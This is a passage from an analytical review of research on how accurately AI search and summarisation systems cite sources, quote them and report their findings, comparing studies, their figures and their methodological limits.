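That is convincing for suitability, since the search tool determines which pages the model can choose from. It is less convincing for fidelity, because the method of extracting citations also varied by provider. Anthropic and Google return the passage that each citation covers. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took the two sentences around each link, which could include a claim that the link was not meant to support. Some of the 30-point gap between Claude Haiku and GPT-5 may therefore come from the difference in extraction methods.

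Comparisons within a provider avoid this problem. Anthropic's larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did about as well as Haiku. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, had a fidelity failure rate of 18.0%, against 34.1% for its standard model, and cited half as many pages. Suitability barely changed, so reasoning seems to have improved how the model used its sources but not which ones it got.

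As in SourceCheckup, the failure rates are much higher for whole answers than for single citations. The share of answers with at least one citation that failed in one of the three ways ranged from 71% (Claude Haiku) to 96% (xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning). Failures also cluster within answers here. Claude Sonnet's fidelity failure rate was 13.1%, and its answers had 12.7 citations on average. If the failures were independent and every answer had that many citations, 83% of its answers would contain at least one fidelity failure, but only 62.9% did.

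### Deep research systems

Published estimates of how reliable citations are in deep research reports vary widely. Rao and colleagues cite results from two benchmarks. On DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of tasks from real Perplexity users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

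The broadest comparison in 2026 is lower still. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write reports on questions from DeepResearch Bench and a second benchmark. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are some of the results:

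| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

Strict grading probably accounts for a good deal of the gap, since models are unlikely to have become this much worse in a year on partly the same questions. Onweller and colleagues scored a citation as a failure whenever the grader was uncertain. Their program also assigned a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If the link was for the last sentence only, the earlier ones would count as unsupported. The choice of grader also affects the scores, as Goo and colleagues showed by comparing five automatic graders.

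Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the models searched. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make at most two tool calls, their sources supported about 80% of their cited claims. With up to 150 calls, the share fell to 17% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for Opus, though the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with too many passages in its input confuses where each fact came from.

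Overload is a reasonable guess, but the experiment does not isolate it. A model that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. GPT-5.4's score also fell unevenly, from 79% to 46% between two and ten calls, then only to 37% by 100 calls. If overload were the whole explanation, most of the drop should come at the higher call counts, where the model has the most input.

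Other evidence does not show that citing more sources makes citations worse. In *Verified Misguidance*, the fidelity failure rate was 34% for answers with up to five citations and 28% for those with more than 20, although the two groups contain different mixes of models. Singha Roy and colleagues found that, within a given system, the number of pages cited had almost no relation to how far the conclusions overreached. The effect of extra searching may therefore be specific to how Onweller and colleagues set up their models.

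Asking a model to revise a finished report can also leave fewer of its claims supported. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) compared first drafts with revised versions and found that reports by OpenAI's Deep Research had, on average, seven fewer supported claims and eleven fewer citations after revision. But an open system called DR Tulu kept its citation quality fairly steady.

The clearest improvement since 2023 is that links now usually lead to a real page on the right topic, but there is no comparable evidence that those pages support the claims more often. Liu and colleagues found that about three quarters of citations supported their sentence, and in *Verified Misguidance* about 69% passed on fidelity. The questions and grading rules differed too much for this to show a decline. A newer model will not necessarily cite better. Onweller and colleagues graded every model by the same rules,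 and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat better than Sonnet 4.5.

### Readers' trust in citations

*Verified Misguidance* cites two studies, by Ding and colleagues (2025) and Miroyan and colleagues (2026), as finding that readers consider answers with more citations more credible, whether or not the citations support the answers. This is the most direct evidence on whether readers discount unsupported citations, and it suggests that a system could gain trust just by adding links.

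It is less certain how often people open the links. *Verified Misguidance* states that users rarely verify cited pages, but one of its two sources for this is a 2003 study, done long before AI search, of how people judge the credibility of websites. In the other, Liu and colleagues wrote only that users may not bother to check. The claim is plausible, but these sources support it only weakly.

Liu and colleagues found that engines with more accurate citations tended to be rated less useful, with a correlation of −0.96 across the four engines. Graders rated how useful each answer seemed before they assessed its citations. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5% supported their sentence) and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the least accurate (63.6%) and the highest rating.

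Four engines are a very small sample, and the graders had good reason to rate some answers as unhelpful. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, which made its sentences easy to support but sometimes irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. Still, the result gives a company that trains its system on users' ratings no particular reason to expect better citations.

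Answers with citations deserve some extra trust, because searching tends to make them more accurate. Amani and colleagues compared answers to the same questions with and without web search, using only questions for which the model had chosen to search. Factual accuracy scores rose with search for three of the four models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3, for example, rose from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 5. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose to search on 83% of all the questions and scored slightly lower with search.

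A reader cannot tell from the answer which citations to trust. *Verified Misguidance* describes a question about vitamin A in fish oil on which all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all of those citations passed on fidelity, while Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed. To find this out, a reader would have to open each page and look for the claim, which takes the time the answer was supposed to save. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that many people with health questions also lack the medical knowledge or journal access needed for such a check.

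## Quotations that are altered or cut off from their context

A quotation placed next to a claim can save the reader from searching the source for the supporting passage. It is also easy to check by string matching. Some debate experiments use a quote tool that marks a debater's quotation as verified if its words occur in the source. But a quotation that passes this check can still mislead.

### Four faults

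Suppose a historian named Ellen Varga writes: "It is often said that the railway ruined the canal towns. In fact, most of them went on growing for thirty years." A model could misuse this passage in four ways.

| Fault | What the model writes | What a checker needs to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed words | Varga notes that most canal towns "continued to expand for decades" | The text of the book |
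| Wrong source | A railway director said that most of the towns "went on growing for thirty years" | The text of the book, including who is speaking |
| Too short for the claim | The railway brought the towns new trade, and most of them "went on growing for thirty years" | Only the claim and the quotation |
| Decontextualised | Varga argues that "the railway ruined the canal towns" | The text around the quotation |

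A string match catches the changed words but misses the misattributed quotation involving the railway director, because those words do appear in the book and the program does not check who said them. The quotation about growth is accurate, and the claim about trade may be true, but a careful reader can see without opening the book that Varga's words do not mention trade.

The last example is a decontextualised quotation, which is a verbatim quotation whose apparent meaning changes once the reader sees the surrounding text. Varga mentions the view only to reject it. The answer quotes the right book word for word, and the quotation seems to support the claim in full, so neither a string match nor a careful reading of the answer would reveal the problem. Quoting more of the book might supply the missing evidence about trade, but it would refute the claim that Varga blames the railway.

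### Changed words and wrong speakers in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports a test in 18 countries and 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible, and its journalists rated the answers. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

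Of these answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation, and 12% of those had a significant problem with quotation accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which implies about 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. An answer can contain several quotations, so the share of quotations that were faulty is probably lower. The 12% includes quotations that were invented, altered or credited to the wrong person, and the report does not give separate figures for each.

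Some altered quotations keep the general sense of the original. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer contained three faulty quotations, two of which appear to be invented. The third was from Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union, who had spoken of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" and a lack of "compensation".

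Other changes alter the meaning. The European Parliament had insisted that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity quoted it as saying that the criteria "remain unmet", which turns a statement of principle into a finding about Turkey. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he called the trade war stupid, and the Canadian journalist who rated the answer thought ChatGPT had probably picked up the error from them.

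A companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), treats wrong or misleading descriptions of the speaker as a separate fault. ChatGPT wrongly credited President Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair"; the source attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice-president, JD Vance. A tool that checked only whether the quoted words appeared in the source would verify both quotations.

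The 12% is only a rough estimate. The share of answers with a significant quotation problem varied by broadcaster, from 2% to 25%. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers to the common questions, many of which contained no quotations, and the journalists may have applied the scale differently despite efforts to keep their ratings consistent.

The test followed an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, which used answers from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC-rated answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant context problems from 22% to 13%. The first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used only free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a statement from the German broadcaster DW, the organisations were looking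 for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The assistants have since moved to newer models, so the 2025 figures describe outdated systems.

### How often people misreport their sources

The news study did not rate journalists' own articles by the same rules, so it has no human comparison. Manual checks of citations in scientific papers provide a partial baseline, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite two in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*. Cobb and colleagues (2024) examined 3,347 citations in 89 articles from eight prominent psychology journals and classified 81.2% as accurate. Smith and colleagues (2020) examined 250 citations in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science* and found errors in 25%.

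In this research, a "quotation error" means that a paper misreports the content of its source, whether or not it quotes any words. The human rates are therefore more comparable to the rates of unsupported citations in AI search than to the 12% for news quotations. In *Verified Misguidance*, about 31% of the citations failed on fidelity, compared with 19% to 25% in the two samples of scientific papers.

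The real gap may be wider, because *Verified Misguidance* graded more leniently than Smith and colleagues, who had a separate category for citations with minor inaccuracies. Even so, a reader who checks a model's citations against the scientific literature cannot assume that the literature reports its own sources correctly. Neither manual check measures altered wording separately, so there is still no human baseline for the news assistants' figure.

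### Exact quotations that do not cover the claim

Clinicians rarely have time to search a guideline for the sentence behind a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University tested whether models can give them the necessary evidence in the answer itself. They used four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association, covering heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes.

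GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections. In each set, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the choices with a patient. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selected the relevant sections for each question, and all 14 tested models received the same ones. The tested models had to answer in two or three short sentences and put a short verbatim quotation after each claim. The questions came from the guidelines, so evidence for the answers existed, and Zhang and colleagues describe the setting as close to the best case for the models.

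DeepSeek-V4-Flash then picked out the sentences in each answer that made a checkable clinical claim. A program tested whether a citation followed each claim and whether the quotation occurred in the cited section. It allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation and differences in format, such as capital letters and spacing. Finally, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the question, the claim and the quotations that had passed, and decided whether the quotations supported the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradicted it.

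Most of the models copied accurately. For 11 of the 14, at least 94% of the quotations passed the string match. The other three were small models: GPT-4.1 mini (66%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (69%) and GLM-4.7-Flash (79%). So changed words are a minor problem for larger current models when the source text is in their input. The news assistants did worse, but they were older, and the journalists could not tell how much of each article the assistant had in its input.

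Accurate copying did not mean that the quotations established the claims. The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show how far the two can diverge:

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 658 | 536 |
| With at least one verbatim quotation | 645 (98.0%) | 527 (98.3%) |
| Fully supported by the quotations | 244 (37.1%) | 405 (75.6%) |
| Fully supported after a search for missing evidence | 560 (85.1%) | 497 (92.7%) |

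All of Opus 5's quotations passed the string match, but they fully supported only 244 of its 658 claims. They partially supported another 399, gave no support to two, and contradicted none.

The last row of the table shows whether the missing evidence was available to quote. For each partially supported claim that contained an extra detail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the sections that the answering model had received and copied any passage that established the claim. A program confirmed that each passage was verbatim. The search found evidence for 316 of Opus 5's claims, which gives (244 + 316) ÷ 658 = 85.1%, and for 92 of GPT-5.4's claims, which gives (405 + 92) ÷ 536 = 92.7%.

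For most of the details that Opus 5 left without evidence, the model therefore probably had the evidence in its input but quoted something else, or too little. That is much less serious than making up a dose, but the reader of the answer can't tell the difference. The recovered shares may be somewhat too high, because the same model judged whether each recovered passage was sufficient, and Zhang and colleagues report no human check of that step.

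Two of the paper's authors checked the support grader by labelling 70 pairs of claim and quotation without seeing its labels. The grader agreed with each of them about as closely as they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85). But whenever an author and the grader disagreed, the author had rated the claim as better supported. Of the 30 pairs that the grader labelled partially supported, one author labelled four fully supported and the other labelled five.

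If the grader made this error at the same rate on Opus 5's 399 partially supported claims, 53 to 67 of them deserved full marks, which would raise the model's share from 37% to about 45–47%. This correction is rough and based on 30 pairs from several models. Opus 5 would still be far behind GPT-5.4, whose share would rise to about 79%.

Other checks changed the scores more than the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues ran the whole test twice more, Opus 5 scored 43% both times and GPT-5.4 scored 81% and 79%, so the headline figure for Opus 5 is the lowest of its three scores. Using GPT-5 mini as the grader gave almost the same results as using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Grok 4.3 was stricter. Of the claims backed with a verbatim quotation, it judged 30% of Opus 5's and 64% of GPT-5.4's to be fully supported. The gap between the two models was at least 34 percentage points with every grader.

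### What the quotations leave out

The grader also recorded how each claim went beyond its quotation. The counts below cover claims whose quotation was verbatim but did not fully support them.

| Shortfall | How the claim goes beyond the quotation | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported addition | Adds a point that the quotation does not mention | 347 | 98 |
| Strength inflation | Turns "may consider" into "should", or drops a hedge | 40 | 14 |
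| Scope inflation | Extends a statement about one group to everyone | 9 | 9 |
| Causal upgrade | Presents an association as a cause | 5 | 1 |

In one case, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The supporting quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. A clinician would have to open the guideline to confirm the week, which the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary.

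A claim overstates a quotation if it goes further than the quotation does on a point, and adds to it if the quotation doesn't address that point. For example, if a quotation recommends a drug for adults with diabetes, a claim that recommends it for all adults is an overstatement. If the quotation mentions the drug without specifying a group, a claim about all adults is an unsupported addition. A claim that does both counts as an overstatement.

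Across all 14 models, 87% of the shortfalls were unsupported additions, 9% were strength inflation and 4% were scope inflation. Causal upgrades made up less than 1%, perhaps because guidelines mostly recommend treatments and seldom report associations that a model could turn into causes. Overall, the grader found that about 6% of the claims with a verbatim quotation overstated it. The models usually quoted text that agreed with their claims, but they added information that the quotations did not contain.

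Opus 5's quotations fully supported its claims less often than GPT-5.4's did, even when Zhang and colleagues compared claims of similar length. They made this comparison because sentences with more details need more evidence, and 52% of Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, against 29% of GPT-5.4's. For claims under 25 words, the quotations fully supported 59% of Opus 5's and 81% of GPT-5.4's. The shares were 43% and 76% for claims of 25 to 34 words, and 28% and 72% for claims of 35 words or more.

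If Opus 5 had kept its success rate in each length band but written short and long claims in the same proportions as GPT-5.4, about 45% of its quoted claims would have had full support, instead of the actual 38%. GPT-5.4 achieved 77%, so by this estimate length explains about seven points of the 39-point gap.

However, word counts are an imperfect measure of content. Two 30-word sentences can contain different numbers of doses, dates and conditions, so Opus 5 may have included more in sentences of the same length. It quoted an average of about 285 characters per claim, compared with about 260 for GPT-5.4, so the difference must lie in how much its claims asserted or which passages it quoted. The study does not separate these two explanations.

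The wording of the prompt also affected how well the quotations supported the claims. The original prompt asked for a short passage, which encourages a model to leave evidence out. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the share of all claims that were fully supported rose from 37% to 54% for Opus 5 and from 76% to 88% for GPT-5.4. Across the models, quotations became about 27% longer on average. A developer can therefore close part of the gap with one sentence in the prompt.

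### Quotations whose surroundings change the meaning

None of these checks would catch the false statement about Varga's view of the railway. The string match would find her words, and a grader given only the quotation and the claim would conclude that the quotation supports the claim. If a guideline states that a drug is "not recommended for routine use", a quotation that drops the "not" is still an exact match. Ellipses add another risk, because the matching rule in *Verifiable by Construction* requires the fragments to appear in the right order but sets no limit on how much text an ellipsis can skip.

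Almost every quotation leaves something out, so a checker needs a way to decide which omissions matter. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes a test for a related problem. Many fact-checking programs split a long answer into single claims and check each one separately, so a claim that has lost its context can get the wrong verdict.

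Their example is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. A program might extract the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", and a person might think it needs no more context. But if Smith opposes regulation in healthcare or AI, a search could turn up his statements on those subjects, and the program could mark the claim as false even though the original sentence was true.

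Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context is a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict on a claim. To test this, they write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version, and compare the verdicts. If only one version is judged supported, the missing context mattered. A claim that "the court" helped secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount leaves out the court's name, but only one court fits, so adding the name should not change the verdict.

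Versions of a claim with and without its context can also get the same verdict for different reasons. The claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence describing Stephen Miller, a Trump adviser, as the architect of an immigration policy. A search on the short version might find a John Miller who designs buildings. Both versions would then count as supported, but the evidence for the short one would concern the wrong man. Metropolitansky and Larson regard this as a failure wherever the reasons for a verdict matter. They matter for quotations because a reader relies on the quoted words as the reason to believe the claim.

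The same principle can be applied to quotations by checking whether the source still supports the claim when the surrounding text is restored. The quotation about the ruined towns fails this test because Varga's next sentence reverses the verdict. A quotation that left out only "In fact" before "most of them went on growing for thirty years" would pass. Metropolitansky and Larson's exact procedure does not apply here, though, because it requires the fuller version to imply the shorter one. For example, a statement that Smith supports regulation of electric vehicles implies that he supports some regulation. A full account of Varga's view, by contrast, implies the opposite of what the model wrote.

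In one case from the news study, missing context changes the message. ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but ChatGPT left out the source's explanation that only 29 of the events had enough data for a detailed investigation. A reader would therefore conclude that climate change intensified 11% of the events, when it intensified 25 of the 29 that researchers could examine, or 86%. ChatGPT did not quote the source word for word here, but a verbatim quotation of the two numbers alone would have misled readers in the same way.

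Readers may also need context to tell whether a statement is serious. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as if it were reporting. Gemini also altered the wording slightly, but even with the exact words, readers would not have known that the speaker was joking.

The EBU and BBC found significant context problems in 14% of all answers, including 23% of Copilot's and around 10% of each of the other assistants'. The journalists rated whether the whole answer gave a non-expert enough information and the relevant points of view. An answer could therefore fail without quoting anything, so these figures don't measure how often assistants quoted out of context. Copilot had the fewest problems with direct quotations and the most with context, perhaps because its answers were the shortest.

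None of these studies measured how often models quote out of context. Zhang and colleagues did not give their support grader the text around the quotations. Their search for missing evidence used whole sections but looked only for passages that supported the claim, so it would not have flagged a passage that undermined it. Metropolitansky and Larson tested claims extracted from answers, and the news study rated missing context for the answer as a whole. A high share of verified quotations, such as Opus 5's 100%, therefore does not show how many of them are taken out of context.

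To measure directly how often quotations are taken out of context, graders could take the claims that quotations appear to support in full and grade them again with the surrounding text in view. The share of verdicts that changed would be the rate of decontextualised quotation among those claims. This would mean re-reading 244 claims for Opus 5 and 405 for GPT-5.4. Clinical guidelines might produce a low rate because they seldom describe a view at length in order to reject it. Court judgments, book reviews and literature surveys often do, so a test that left them out could miss much of the problem.

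## Misreading a source and overstating what it shows

A model can misreport a document's findings even when it has the whole text in its input and quotes nothing out of context. One common error is overgeneralisation, which means stating a finding for more people, cases or times than the study covers. Suppose a trial report says, "Most of the 80 night-shift nurses in the trial slept longer with a light lamp." A summary could widen this finding in several ways.

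| Change | Sentence in the summary | How it goes further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped qualifiers | Night-shift nurses sleep longer with a light lamp | It could mean some, most or all nurses |
| Past tense to present | Most night-shift nurses sleep longer with a light lamp | It covers nurses outside the trial |
| Description to advice | Night-shift nurses should use a light lamp | It recommends something the report does not |

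Linguists call a sentence like the one without qualifiers a generic: a present-tense statement about a whole category that gives no quantity.

A real summary can make several of these changes at once. One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and it called the drug safe although the trial's stated conclusion did not mention safety.

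### Counting overgeneralisations

The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), for which Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from multidisciplinary science journals such as *Nature*.

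Two coders checked the results in every text for generics, present-tense claims and advice. A text with at least one of these counted as "generalised". A third person coded 100 of the texts without knowing which were machine-written, and agreed closely with the first two (Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The coders judged only whether the summary went further than the original, not whether a broader claim was true or justified.

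The medical abstracts give the clearest results, because only 20 of the 100 originals were generalised. In the science journals the figure was 88, which left the models little room to generalise further. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries of the medical abstracts were generalised, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

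| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee calculated overgeneralisation rates by subtracting the 20 generalised originals from each figure. ChatGPT-4o's rate with the simple request was 45%, the net result of widening 48 restricted abstracts and narrowing three generalised ones.

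Llama 3.3 had the highest rate, 73%, when instructed to avoid inaccuracies. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item from Peters's own institution, Utrecht University, reported this as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study did not measure accuracy in that sense, so the news item overstates the finding in much the way the study describes.

### The comparison with human summaries

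Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for clinicians. The models' summaries were more likely to be generalised (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Suppose 30 of 100 expert-written summaries contained broad generalisations, which gives odds of 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Odds 4.85 times as high would be 2.08, or about 68 of 100 summaries, so the models would generalise a little more than twice as often as the experts. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare in both groups. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the models' summaries as nearly five times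 more likely to contain broad generalisations, and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* repeated the claim.

The figure also averages over models with very different results. The published coefficients imply an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models, although they had some of the lowest rates on the abstracts.

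The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so it is possible to summarise a trial without widening its conclusions. However, experts writing for clinicians have good reason to be careful, and a university press office might have done worse. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* had a different result in a smaller test, which compared summaries of one consensus document on knee rehabilitation. The paper warns against taking this as evidence that models and experts summarise equally well, because there were few summaries and the experts had helped to develop the document.

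### Accuracy prompts and newer models

Most models did worse when asked not to introduce inaccuracies. Across the abstract summaries, this instruction nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). Asking the model to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this. They also tried only one wording of the accuracy instruction. That wording does not mention scope, so a model could follow it and still write in the present tense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised slightly less with the instruction than without it.

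The finding that newer models did worse rests partly on an uneven comparison. The researchers ran most of the older models through a programming interface with a fixed temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They used most of the newer ones through public websites, where the temperature is unknown. This matters because lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

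The comparison between the two Llama models is cleaner because both ran through the interface at the same temperature. The newer one generalised 89 abstracts, against 51 for its predecessor. ChatGPT-4.5, however, did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee treat Claude as the exception because none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. But the count rose from 19 for Claude 2 to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was twice the number in the originals, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). Claude may therefore have followed the same trend from a lower starting point.

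### Whether the coding measures a real fault

In the online essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study treats every departure from an abstract's wording as an error. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper. In the discussion section, scientists routinely say what their results might mean for other people and places, and readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. He argues that without a rule for telling a reasonable inference from an exaggeration, the study measures how closely models stick to a text, not how badly they distort the evidence.

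The coding strengthens this objection because generics are in the present tense by definition, and so is advice such as "should be considered". Any text with one of the three signs therefore contains a present-tense claim, so in practice the score depends on verb tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's published breakdown for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number of shifts from past to present tense for every model and prompt.

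The score therefore gives the same weight to very different changes. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is" and kept the reference to adults with obesity. This counts as an overgeneralisation, just as the dulaglutide summary does, although it would mislead few readers.

Grawitch's appeal to discussion sections is less convincing. A model given only an abstract has no access to the discussion, so it has no basis for extending the paper's claim. The *Journal Watch* writers also showed that summaries do not need such extensions. Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, and ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not reliably produce the same generalisations. As he acknowledges, a trial with one article is only anecdotal.

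Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people and two chatbots 18 research conclusions, each worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. Across the whole sample, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics.

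That is a modest difference, and it was about half a point larger for psychologists than for laypeople. An earlier study of laypeople, which Peters and colleagues cite, found no difference. So a change of tense alone probably misleads the general public less than the 73% figure suggests. Omitting a dose or a patient group is more serious, but the headline score does not separate these omissions from changes of tense.

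The people and the chatbots also differed in how they would report a result. When asked for the best wording for a statistically significant finding of medium size, 64% of the people chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version in 52% of its answers, often justifying the choice as clear and direct.

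### Certainty in newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle certainty rather than scope. In one example, a radiology report mentioned a lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, presented the disease as the explanation in its paraphrase.

The researchers asked models to paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings and to rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each version with the original, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that sounded more certain. People agree poorly on such judgements, but the grader came closer to the average human view than a typical individual did. These are the results of the news task for the largest model tested from each of three companies:

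| Model | Became more certain | Became less certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

All three models often changed the certainty of a finding, but not in the same direction. GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them, so not all current models tend to exaggerate. Human-written news articles about the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases, but the comparison is loose because the journalists may have had extra information.

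Strengthening outnumbered weakening by a wider margin when five other models, mostly smaller ones, worked from 500 whole abstracts. The models changed the certainty of between 15% and 25% of the claims, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The grading method for this part has not yet been fully checked against human judgement.

Repeated rewriting can make overstatement worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% were more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% were after five. A summary of a summary may therefore be less cautious than its author or reader realises.

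The 2025 study found that accuracy prompts backfired and that a low temperature reduced overgeneralisation, but neither finding held in Belem and colleagues' tests. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty reduced the share of altered findings from 64% to 42% in the news task. Lowering the temperature to 0 increased distortion. The two studies measured different things on different models, so neither result refutes the other, but users can't assume that accuracy prompts backfire or that a low temperature helps.

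### A test on 102 articles

Models can also misjudge how much a document discusses a subject. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, using research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a manual review that identified 102 articles using the term, of which 18 discuss the plume substantially and 84 mention it only in passing. The researchers could therefore count both the articles a tool missed and the ones it misread.

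The researchers ran six tools in July and August 2026, with one prompt for each task and one run per tool. Small differences between tools may therefore be due to chance, and the results may not hold for other subjects or prompts.

The first task was to find the articles. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42, and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. Gemini Deep Research reported 35 but named only 16 that the researchers could confirm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 15, and Claude's web interface found seven. Together the five tools found 57. Of the 18 substantial articles, each tool found between four and 12.

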